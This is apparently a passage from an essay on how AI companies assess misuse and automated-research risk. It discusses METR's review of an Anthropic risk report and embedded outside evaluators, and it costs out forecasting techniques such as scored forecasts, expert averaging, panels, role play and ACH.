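In a February report, Anthropic rated the risk from AI that automates research as very low. METR, an outside reviewer, examined that part of the report with access to unpublished material. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* concludes that the report does not adequately support the rating, and criticises the rigour of its argument and its interpretation of results. METR (2026) published its original review alongside the updated one, which takes account of changes it expected Anthropic to make.

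METR's criticism came from people who had studied the evidence and disagreed, which Nemeth found more useful than dissent from an assigned devil's advocate. But METR could test only the argument, and a conclusion can be correct even if the reasons for it are weak. METR had no figure to dispute because Anthropic had written only "very low". If Anthropic had written 0.5% and METR 3%, they could have looked for a question that would resolve within months and for which the two estimates implied different answers.

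The review also covered automated research, not misuse, and outside review of the misuse sections remains largely optional. Anthropic's policy requires outside review only if a report covers a model that can automate or dramatically speed up AI research and the public version is significantly redacted. Anthropic said in its amended securities filing (November 2026) that it had met the first condition. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects most of its board, can also request a review, but thezvi notes that the trust did not request one for the August report.

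Some reviewers now work inside the companies. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). These groups publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

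These arrangements solve much of the secrecy problem because the reviewers can see information that outsiders cannot. However, the organisations are best known for studying how AI systems behave, and a misuse estimate also depends on how criminals and terrorists behave. A company could offer the same access to a former fraud investigator or a specialist in biological weapons programmes.

Independence also depends on who chooses and pays the reviewers. Anthropic writes in its proposals to governments that "self-assessment is not enough" and warns that companies may pick the most generous reviewer. It suggests that an agency rate reviewers on criteria such as the rigour of their public reasoning, and assign highly rated ones to companies at random. If every reviewer also had to forecast the answers to ten questions about the next six months, the agency could rate reviewers on their accuracy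 as well as their arguments.

Anthropic wants the law to require risk reports on four dangers, including cyberattacks, but its own risk reports do not treat cyberattacks as a separate threat. Thezvi calls the omission odd. Anthropic has more data from banned accounts on cyber misuse than on any other kind, so cyber misuse would be a good place to begin forecasting.

### What each technique would take

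The table gives invented but realistic workloads for one quarter.

| Technique | Use | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Scored forecasts | 12 people, 20 questions, two rounds | 480 |
| Averaging | 3 people spend 15 minutes on each of 20 existing judgements | 15 |
| Outside panel | 10 people for 8 hours each, and 40 hours to organise | 120 |
| Role play | 10 runs of one situation, 5 players for 3 hours, and 30 hours to prepare | 180 |
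| ACH | 10 cases, 2 analysts for 3 hours each | 60 |

A company could start making scored forecasts within weeks if it limited them to detected misuse. A first round with six employees, ten questions and no second round would take 60 hours in total. The company should write the rule for resolving each question in advance and choose someone other than a forecaster to apply it. Anthropic could publish the results in its risk reports. Its policy requires each report to review changes to safeguards, earlier decisions to use new models internally and missed goals, but not the accuracy of earlier ratings. Adding that review would require one more sentence in the policy. A company could also forecast severe harm, but it should label those forecasts as judgements that it may never be able to score.

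Averaging experts' estimates needs almost no new work, because companies already consult several experts about each threat. They would ask each expert for a number before the experts talk to each other, then record the median and the spread. Suppose four specialists put the chance that a model would help a beginner make a weapon at 1%, 2%, 5% and 40%. A paragraph they wrote together might call the chance "low". Someone who saw the separate estimates would ask the fourth specialist what the others had missed.

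An outside panel takes fewer hours of work than an internal forecasting round but longer to arrange, because the company must find people, check them and agree on contracts. The company could recruit a standing panel once a year and ask it only the questions on which employees have the most to gain from a reassuring answer or the least experience. The reviewers who already work inside Anthropic and OpenAI could answer the same questions without a new access agreement, if the companies let them publish their answers.

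Role play takes the most time per answer, at 180 hours to forecast one decision. It makes sense for a few choices in which an attacker will respond to the company, such as whether to close a gang's accounts at once or watch them first. Companies that follow the Frontier Model Forum's advice to hold tabletop exercises already do much of this work. They could also have each team write down its prediction beforehand, and run the exercise several times instead of once.

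ACH would be the easiest technique to adopt because it needs no outsiders or new data, and the analysts in the UK trial learned it in half a day. It suits the investigators who work out who is behind an account, but not the people who estimate how many such accounts exist. The investigators would still have to add a base rate to the matrix. The company should begin with cases in which a court, a victim or another company is likely to reveal the answer, because only then can it tell whether the extra three hours spent on ACH helped.
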